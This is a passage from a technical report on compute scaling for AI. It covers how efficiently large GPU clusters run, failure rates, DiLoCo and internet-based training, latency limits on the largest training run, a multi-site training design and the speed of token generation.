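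More GPUs can also speed up each step without changing the batch, by splitting the model into smaller parts. Min estimated the gain with a simulation of H100s that included communication delays. For the 70-billion-parameter model, using 8 times as many GPUs made steps 3.75 times faster, so each GPU contributed less than half as much. Splitting the model further gave no gain. Even if the whole speed-up applied to the 22.6-year run, training would take about six years.

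## Measured performance of large clusters and of training spread over several sites

The formulas and simulations described so far leave out much of what slows a real cluster, such as congested networks, faulty chips and software bugs. Several organisations have published measurements from large training runs that include these losses.

### Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the Alps supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The training run lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours.

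The team measured strong scaling by training on 32 to 4,096 GPUs with the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens. With 4,096 GPUs the efficiency was about 80%, so 128 times as many GPUs made training about 102 times as fast. This efficiency is relative to 32 GPUs, so it leaves out any that those 32 had already lost to communication. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, so this is about 300 trillion FLOP/s, or 31% of the chip's peak.

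Under Amdahl's formula, an efficiency of 80% implies that serial work takes up 0.2% of the running time on 32 GPUs. The formula then predicts 67% efficiency for 8,192 GPUs and 33% for 32,768. The team did not test those sizes, and the real figures could be lower because communication delays also tend to grow with the number of GPUs.

Early runs were much slower and less steady. Small control messages got stuck behind bulk data until engineers gave them a separate traffic class. The team combined many small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. Other users' jobs interfered with reading the training data, so the team moved the data to faster storage. Engineers also worked around a bug that crashed servers and shifted part of each chip's power budget from memory to arithmetic.

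Some faults hardly mattered until the team used thousands of GPUs. One software library occasionally crashed when a job started. If each of 1,024 servers had a 0.5% chance of crashing at the start, a job that needed all of them would fail more than 99% of the time.

Engineers seldom publish this much about configurations that failed. Most published figures show what a skilled team achieved at one cluster size after a lot of tuning, but not how an untuned cluster would perform or whether a better arrangement exists.

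### Why one slow chip delays the others

In synchronized training, the all-reduce at each gradient step cannot finish until every GPU has sent its share, so each step takes as long as the slowest GPU. Suppose each GPU has a one-in-100,000 chance of stalling for a second during any given step. About 1% of steps would lose a second with 1,000 GPUs, compared with 63% with 100,000 GPUs.

When one GPU fails completely, the whole run stops. Standard software waits about ten minutes for the failed GPU's message before giving up. The GPUs then reload the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeat any steps taken since. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a monitoring system that shortens the wait by detecting a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

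A slow GPU is hard to find because the others slow down with it. Meta's engineers find it by recording how long each GPU spends in exchanges with the others (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). The slow GPU spends the least time in these exchanges because it arrives last and hardly waits, while the healthy ones wait a long time for it.

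Chips can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the all-reduce spreads these numbers to every GPU. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that such errors caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In a later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

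### Failures and utilization in larger clusters

A cluster with more parts fails more often. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 network links that each last five years on average. Five years is about 2.6 million minutes, so some link in the cluster will fail roughly every 26 minutes.

The table compares published runs by effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. The Llama 3 figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The interval for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server. ByteDance's incident count includes stops to change the code.

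| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | about 3 hours | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, fully synchronized | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, with fault-tolerant replicas | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

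The 44% comes from restarts, which take up to 10 minutes at this size and leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

By these figures, 32,000 GPUs that train 96% of the time do as much productive work as 30,700 perfectly reliable ones, and 100,000 fully synchronized GPUs do as much as 44,000 perfectly reliable ones. Tripling the cluster would therefore increase productive GPU time by only 43%, even if communication took no longer.

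To reduce the time lost to failures, Meta divided the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the others continue with a smaller batch. The repaired replica fetches the current parameters from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which its parameters match theirs again. This cut the time lost per failure to 3 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on model quality with only 256.

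Utilization measures how well the chips are used while training is under way, which effective training time does not, but companies publish it less often for their largest clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 55.2% for ByteDance's MegaScale system, which trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. That is more than twice the 25% average that Pedersen and colleagues found across H100 jobs. Tuning accounts for some of the variation. In two ByteDance jobs on 9,600 GPUs, software improvements during the run raised utilization to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level.

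### Delay and bandwidth by distance

Meta's clusters of 100,000 GPUs fill several buildings, with the racks in each building grouped into zones. Salpekar and colleagues compare delays with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) gives delays in microseconds and the share of full bandwidth available when all the GPUs send data at once.

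| Location of the two GPUs | Delay, relative to the same rack | Delay, microseconds | Share of full bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | – | – |
| Different racks, same zone | 7 | – | – |
| Different zones, about 5 km | 15 | 20–30 | 1/2 to 1/4 |
| Different buildings, tens of km | 30 | 50 or more | 1/3 or less |
| Different regions, over 200 km | – | 100 to several thousand | 1/8 or less |

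Combined, the two sets of figures imply a delay of about 2 microseconds within a rack. Light in glass fibre takes 20 milliseconds, or 10,000 times as long, to travel the roughly 4,000 kilometres across the United States.

Meta's engineers keep most traffic local by using tensor and expert parallelism only within a zone, pipeline parallelism between zones, and data parallelism between buildings. They overlap the exchange of gradients with computation, which hides much of the delay. In the 100,000-GPU runs, 11.3% of traffic passed between buildings, and 99% of the delays between buildings were at most 85 microseconds.

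The faster way to split training across slow links depends on the model. Li and colleagues tested two models on groups of H100s joined by links with a sixteenth of full bandwidth. For a 17-billion-parameter model without experts, data parallelism across the slow links was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. Extra experts add parameters, and so increase the gradients exchanged in data parallelism, but they do not enlarge the outputs that one pipeline stage passes to the next.

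The same team connected clusters through up to 500 kilometres of fibre, which adds about 2.5 milliseconds of delay. With that delay on a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer-time formula given earlier implies that an 8-megabyte message would average only 3 gigabytes per second, and a 2-gigabyte message 47. Large messages can therefore use most of a long link's bandwidth, but the 2-gigabyte all-reduce needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometres. Meta's links between regions also lose more than 20 times as many packets as those within a building.

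### How DiLoCo works

Instead of exchanging gradients at every step, DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site takes H gradient steps by itself, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site calculates the difference θ − θₘ, which summarises the effect of all H steps.
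4. The sites average these differences in an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. This optimizer has momentum, which means that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.
6. Every site copies the new θ and begins the next round.

Without the second optimizer, the sites would simply average their parameters, which gives noticeably worse models.

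DiLoCo divides total communication by H but doesn't reduce the peak, because all the data still has to move at the end of each round. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges, but a larger loss as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

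### Decoupled DiLoCo

In DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still makes the others wait at the end of a round. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, and a separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared parameters on general-purpose processors. In the experiments, the syncer merged one of 24 parameter fragments per step, so each fragment was merged every 24 steps. The learners kept training during the merges.

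The syncer can proceed once one learner has reported, but it allows a short grace period for others to join. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPU chips, the chips did useful work 84% of the time when the syncer waited for all eight. When it proceeded after the first report, useful work rose to 100% of the time, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

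The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful work. Ordinary data-parallel training did so for 58% of the time if it could continue without the affected chips, and 27% if it couldn't. Google DeepMind's announcement, Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, compares the 88% only with the 27%. The failure rates and the number of chips are hypothetical, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

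The announcement also gives the bandwidth needed between eight data centres as 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 for ordinary training. According to the full paper, these figures come from simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, and are the bandwidths needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The lower figure depends on sending the updates as 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second, a sixtieth of the requirement for ordinary training.

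Any loss in model quality was small. The announcement reports an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo, against 64.4% for ordinary training. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, while ordinary training scored 67.8 and 56.2. The largest gap in these comparisons was about two points, on image tasks with a 5-billion-parameter model. Nobody has published such a comparison for the largest AI models, which are far bigger.

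The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in a real test across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each step took about as long as it did within one data centre. According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

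### Training over the internet

Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, exchanging the full gradients of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days per step, so its roughly 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo makes distributed training practical for smaller models. The groups that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

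In May and June 2026, Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that 330 outside machines took part over 40 days, about 60 at a time, alongside machines that Pluralis ran. The outside machines had a median download speed of 703 megabits per second and a median delay of 28 milliseconds.

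Agora, the system they used, splits the model's layers into seven pipeline stages and keeps several copies of each stage on different machines. Each 4,096-token passage would normally require sending 671 megabits from one stage to the next, which would take over three seconds at 200 megabits per second, the slowest download speed Pluralis allowed. Pluralis therefore designed the layers so that a hundredth as many numbers could carry the same information. To keep the copies of a stage from drifting too far apart, the machines averaged a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. In the stages that outside machines helped run, communication took a median of 139 milliseconds per passage and computation took 276.

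The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its machines had a combined peak arithmetic rate equal to that of about 40 H100s. For the same peak rate, its throughput was 63% of that of a comparable model on H100s in a data centre, so about 26 H100s in a data centre could have processed text just as fast.

The last pipeline stage, which had 16 machines, limited the speed of the other stages. Pluralis chose not to add more machines there. Extra copies would have been more likely to drift apart, and Avraham and colleagues judged that the resulting slowdown in learning would have outweighed the gain in throughput.

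The model's loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the gap reflects only the effect of the unreliable machines and connections. The reference run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest internet-based training runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest AI runs overall. In December 2025, the largest internet-based runs used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, still about 1,000 times less than the largest runs overall. Agora's run used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, so it did not set a record. If both growth rates continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years.

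Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030, mainly because such projects will struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active training network it found delivered about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 1/300 of the computing power of a leading AI data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Based on Folding@home and the hardware behind Bitcoin, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The companies that train the largest models have little reason to join these networks, since they can afford data centres that use the same chips more efficiently.

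## Models that estimate the largest feasible training run

Nobody has trained a model so large that adding GPUs stopped helping. Testing this would take millions of GPUs, so in 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to estimate that limit. With H100s and a three-month deadline, the simulated GPUs became less efficient in runs beyond roughly 10^28 FLOPs, and no number of them could finish a run much larger than 10^31 FLOPs.

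### What the simulation assumes

The simulation starts from the total computation in a training run and calculates how large the model would be. It then tests every way of splitting the work to find the smallest cluster that could finish the run in three months.

The size of the model follows from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived from experiments in 2022. Under this rule, the best model for a given amount of computation is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs 100 times as much computation.

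Batch size and the number of layers also grow with the model. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOPs has batches of about 4 million tokens, and a run a million times larger has batches ten times that size. To see how depth grows, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph looked at the models that the DeepMind researchers had trained, in which the number of layers grew as roughly the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. They found little research on whether this is the best depth.

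The simulated H100s come in groups of eight with fast links, and a slower network connects the groups. Their clock speeds match what real chips sustain under heavy load. The estimates are optimistic because the simulation leaves out some of the arithmetic in a real language model and its GPUs never fail. In Meta's runs on about 100,000 GPUs, failures left only 44% to 80% of the time for training.

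### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the limit of efficient training where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s training a dense model, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, which corresponds to roughly 13 trillion parameters, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOPs, because arithmetic speed increased by a larger factor from the A100 to the H100 than the speed of memory and network links did.

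The limit exists because each server needs a large enough piece of the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that a server with eight H100s must hold a block of each matrix at least 26,400 numbers on a side, or the network cannot transfer data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. The server must also process at least 591 tokens at a time, or its memory cannot supply data fast enough. If batch size and depth grow at about the same rate, a model with ten times as many parameters contains only ten times as many pieces of this minimum size but needs 100 times as much arithmetic. Beyond some size, a run that must finish in three months needs more servers than there are pieces. For H100s, this happens at about 320,000 servers, or 2.5 million GPUs.

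A developer can still go further by cutting the work into smaller pieces and letting the GPUs sit idle part of the time while they wait for data. Utilization then typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times the throughput would take about 20 to 30 times as many GPUs, so a shortage of bandwidth makes a larger run more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Even an efficient run of 10^30 FLOPs would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

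### The latency wall

Delay sets a limit that money cannot overcome. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research, derives it as follows:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, this takes 20N/B gradient steps.
2. If the run must finish in a time t_train, each step can last at most t_train·B/(20N).
3. Each layer contains two large matrix multiplications. A gradient step goes through all the layers forwards and then backwards, so it includes a chain of 4·n_layer multiplications that must follow one another.
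4. Each multiplication, together with the exchange of its results, takes at least t_latency, however many GPUs share it.

The chain has to fit into the time available for a step:

4·n_layer·t_latency ≤ t_train·B/(20N), and so

N ≤ t_train·B ÷ (80·n_layer·t_latency).

For a three-month run (about 7.9 million seconds) with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 3.65 × 10^14, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs by the 120N² formula. The run would have 1.8 billion gradient steps of 4.3 milliseconds each, compared with nearly six seconds per step for the Apertus run on the Alps supercomputer.

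The 9 microseconds include 4.5 for a matrix multiplication, the minimum on an A100, and about the same for communication. This assumes a network in which the delay of an all-reduce doesn't grow with the number of GPUs. With the usual software, the delay grows as the logarithm of the number of servers.

The formula does not include the number of GPUs. Once delay takes up the whole step, ten times as many GPUs would each do a tenth as much work in the same time. This is Amdahl's law, with the chain of delays as the serial part.

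Delay also starts to reduce efficiency before it stops a run. To keep every GPU busy when each holds a single layer, a developer must split the batch into about twice as many microbatches as there are layers. Each GPU then performs six multiplications per microbatch, or 12·n_layer per step instead of 4·n_layer. The largest model that can train this way has a third as many parameters, so it needs a ninth as much computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that delay starts to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10^30 FLOPs for a model with 100 layers. That is still more than 100 times the size at which bandwidth reduces the efficiency of H100s.

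### Changing the assumptions

Total computation grows with the square of N, so moderate changes to the formula's inputs can move the wall a long way:

| Change | Effect on the largest possible run, in FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many GPUs | none |
| Six months instead of three | 4 times larger |
| Half as many layers | 4 times larger |
| A tenth of the delay | 100 times larger |
| Ten times as many tokens per batch | 100 times larger |
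| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 5 times smaller |

The last row matters because developers often train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In NVIDIA's experiments with Muon, for example, the 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Using fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would allow a larger training run but produce a worse model for the same computation.

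Epoch AI considers larger batches the most likely way to raise the limit on training run size. Its main estimate already assumes that batch size grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, and utilization then falls at 2 × 10^28 FLOPs. Epoch AI found that utilization would instead fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOPs if batch size grew at the faster rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2024. A still faster growth law from DeepSeek raised the figure to 3 × 10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic.

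The NVIDIA experiments provide some newer evidence, since Muon worked about as well with 75 million tokens per batch as with 25 million. Replacing 4 million with 75 million in the formula raises the wall about 350-fold. However, that model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token. If such a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters, it needs a tenth as much computation as a model of the same size without experts, so the wall would rise only about 35-fold. Nobody has shown that batches this large work equally well in models without experts.

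Shallower models would also raise the limit on training run size, by many orders of magnitude if developers could keep the number of layers roughly constant while batches grew at the assumed rate. Epoch AI thinks this is less plausible than faster batch growth, but few studies have measured how much performance a model loses by being wide and shallow.

Better hardware helps most when delay and bandwidth improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several imaginary versions of the H100 and its network, again for models without experts:

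| Hardware | Run size at which efficiency starts to fall, in FLOPs |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast links between all GPUs, not only groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 |
| Both changes and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 |

Cutting delays alone gains a factor of 5 and improving the links alone gains a factor of 20, but doing both gains a factor of 2,500, because after either change alone the other problem soon becomes the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delay may be the most that engineers can achieve without fundamentally different technology, because the resulting delay of 0.9 microseconds is only a few times as long as a GPU takes to read from its own memory. According to Epoch AI, delay improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance between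 2017 and 2024.

Developers could also train for longer, but they rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 and expects that runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

All of these estimates assume that every gradient step uses the result of the one before. DiLoCo relaxes this assumption between sites by having them exchange updates only after many steps, but each site still has to work through the layers in order.

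### The largest run so far

When Epoch AI published its summary in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOPs. Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOPs in around three years if they kept growing four- to fivefold per year. But a 400-fold increase at that rate would take about four years, so runs would reach that size in late 2028.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is now that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts it at almost 10^27 calculations, more than 50 million times as many as the first GPT model needed in 2018. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the underlying estimates to Epoch AI. A copy of Epoch AI's research summary from September 2026 still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, as the largest known run.

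GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 1/20 of the 2 × 10^28 FLOPs at which H100s would become inefficient, and about 1/20,000 of the latency wall. It is about 20 times the 2024 record, so the largest runs grew roughly 4.5-fold per year, as Epoch AI had assumed. If they grew fivefold per year from here, they would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOPs in the second half of 2028 and the latency wall around the end of 2032.

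The growth was uneven. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Instead, OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-5's predecessor. The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers all of its training, so its pretraining alone may have used noticeably less than 10^27.

These totals are also uncertain. When a company discloses neither the size of its model nor its hardware, Epoch AI often infers the training computation from test scores. In checks against models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-6 Astra's total could be between 9 and 44 times smaller than the H100 limit.

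The hardware reports are consistent with the estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 30% of their peak 8-bit rate, 100,000 of those GPUs would take about 75 days to do 10^27 FLOPs. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. At the same utilization, they could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOPs in 100 days, a quarter of the H100 limit.

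OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks, which join 72 GPUs with fast links instead of eight. A rough calculation made for this report, using NVIDIA's specifications and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula, gives a limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs for these racks, ten times the H100 figure. The limit is higher because more traffic can stay within the rack, although each GPU's connection to the wider network is no faster than an H100's. By this estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 1/200 of the limit for its hardware.

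Larger runs may already be under way. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Elon Musk said in April that the Colossus 2 data centre was training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Neither had appeared as Grok 5 by early December. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 10-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for each token would need 1.2 × 10^28 FLOPs, over half the H100 limit. If it used only a tenth of them for each token, training on the same amount of text would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOPs.

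Single sites are also approaching the capacity for such runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. At that rate, devoting the whole site to one model for three months would provide about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOPs. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth per year. To keep training runs growing fivefold per year, companies would have to make up the difference in other ways, such as using several sites or a larger share of each one.

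### How reinforcement learning changes the communication

The simulation covers pretraining, in which every GPU contributes to every gradient step. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, generating these attempts is easier to run in parallel than pretraining.

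A group of GPUs that holds a full copy of the model can generate attempts on its own. It needs to receive new parameters occasionally and send back the text it has produced. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, an update is a terabyte, which takes 20 seconds to send over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. A 10,000-token attempt is only about 40 kilobytes. The GPUs that calculate gradients still need frequent all-reduces, but they may be a small fraction of the GPUs in the training run.

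Reinforcement learning has its own serial limit, because the model writes each attempt one token at a time. If the longest attempts take 1,000 seconds and every update has to wait for them, three months allow fewer than 8,000 updates, however many GPUs are available. More GPUs would allow more attempts per update, with diminishing returns. Developers can shorten the wait by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, as long as the mismatch doesn't harm learning.

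### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI also designed a training run for a cluster that no single place in the United States could easily power. The design uses 23 sites near existing gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, spread from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them. Together the sites would supply 10 gigawatts, enough for about 51,000 Grace Blackwell racks with 3.7 million GPUs.

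At 30% utilization, this cluster could do 5 × 10^28 FLOPs in about 100 days. Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes 1.8 million gradient steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

The sites would share the work by data parallelism and combine their gradients in a ring all-reduce. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients total 144 terabytes, and sending them between neighbouring sites at 6 petabits per second takes about another 190 milliseconds. Together these delays come to about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of a gradient step, so the exchanges would add at most five days to the run.

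The 24-millisecond delay is thousands of times longer than the 9 microseconds in the latency-wall calculation, but it occurs only once per step. Splitting each layer across the same network would be impractical, because a model with 120 layers would need 480 exchanges per step, and the delays alone would take 11.5 seconds.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

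Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. A network of sites has more parts that can fail, needs more complicated software and requires permits in many places. For clusters of more than 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to spread the computers across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

The design addresses a different constraint from the one in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation. Epoch AI assumed that the GPUs within each site can work together efficiently and examined only whether the links between sites would slow them down. The result depends heavily on batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth as many as in the design.

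Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's more cautious rule would limit a run of this size and sparsity to batches of about 130 million tokens. Each step would then have to finish in 0.57 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would lengthen the run by nearly 40% unless it overlapped with computation. Keeping the exchange below 5% of the step would leave less than 5 milliseconds for moving the data, after allowing for the travel time of light. Moving it that quickly would require about 40 times the planned bandwidth, far more than the racks at the smallest site could supply. The limit on batch size would therefore cause problems for the design well before the distance between the sites made it impossible.

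## How fast one model can think, and what many copies add

Delay matters even more when a model writes text than when it trains. A training step can last several seconds, so the exchanges between chips may take up only a small part of it. But a model that writes 100 tokens per second has 10 milliseconds for each token. In that time, the token must pass through every layer, and the chips must complete every exchange the layers require.

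### What sets the time per token

Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time. But the chips can process a prompt's tokens together, as they do in training, because all of those tokens exist in advance.

Part of the time needed to generate each token goes to reading the parameters, which takes much longer than the arithmetic when the model serves a single user. Unless the model is a mixture of experts, the chips must read all of its parameters for every token. If N GPUs split each layer, each reads only its own share, so reading takes 1/N as long.

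The GPUs spend most of the remaining time exchanging results. Those that share a layer must complete this exchange, called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can start. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. A large group of GPUs therefore needs about four exchanges per layer.

*Inference economics of language models* approximates the time for one exchange as

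2 µs × (√N − 1).

The square root appears because the most efficient way to split a large matrix across N GPUs is by both rows and columns, so only about √N GPUs contribute to any one sum. A ring all-reduce combines their results by passing data around the ring twice. Each circuit takes √N − 1 hops, and each hop takes about 1 microsecond.

### A worked case

Suppose a model has 200 gigabytes of parameters and needs 200 exchanges per token, as a model with 50 layers would. It runs on GPUs with 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the figure for an H100. Reading all the parameters through one GPU would take 59.7 milliseconds, so

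time per token = 59.7 ms ÷ N + 0.4 ms × (√N − 1).

| GPUs | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 ms | 0.4 ms | 15.3 ms | 65 |
| 8 | 7.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 8.2 ms | 122 |
| 16 | 3.7 ms | 1.2 ms | 4.9 ms | 203 |
| 45 | 1.3 ms | 2.3 ms | 3.6 ms | 277 |
| 100 | 0.6 ms | 3.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 238 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 7.6 ms | 7.7 ms | 129 |

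As GPUs are added, the time per token falls to about 3.6 milliseconds at around 45 GPUs and then rises. With 400 GPUs, the model writes at about the same speed as with eight. Adding more GPUs of the same kind cannot make this model write faster than 277 tokens per second, though it can let more people use the model at once.

At the best size, exchanges take longer than reading from memory. Halving the delay of each hop would cut the minimum time to 2.3 milliseconds, while doubling the memory bandwidth would cut it only to 2.8 milliseconds. Changing the model's design can have the same effect as faster links. For example, Google's PaLM models run two parts of each layer in parallel instead of one after the other, which can halve the number of exchanges.

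The simple formula underestimates the time per token. The paper's fuller calculation adds a base delay of about 6.8 microseconds to every exchange, about 4 microseconds to start each multiplication, and a further delay when an exchange involves more than one server. It also assumes that memory delivers only 75% of its rated bandwidth. Under these assumptions, the minimum time per token for the same 200-gigabyte model is about 7 milliseconds, or roughly 145 tokens per second, with around 50 GPUs.

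Even so, the simple formula matches real services fairly well. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, it gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s, and the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips in 2024 reached about 150. For Llama 3 8B, the maximum is 966, and the fastest provider reached about 400.

Larger models are slower even with the number of GPUs that makes them fastest. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time per token, and doubling the width of the layers raises it by about 60%. If depth grows with size as it did in DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, the minimum time grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements on its own chips fit this rule. PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest had 68 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only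 eight times as long.

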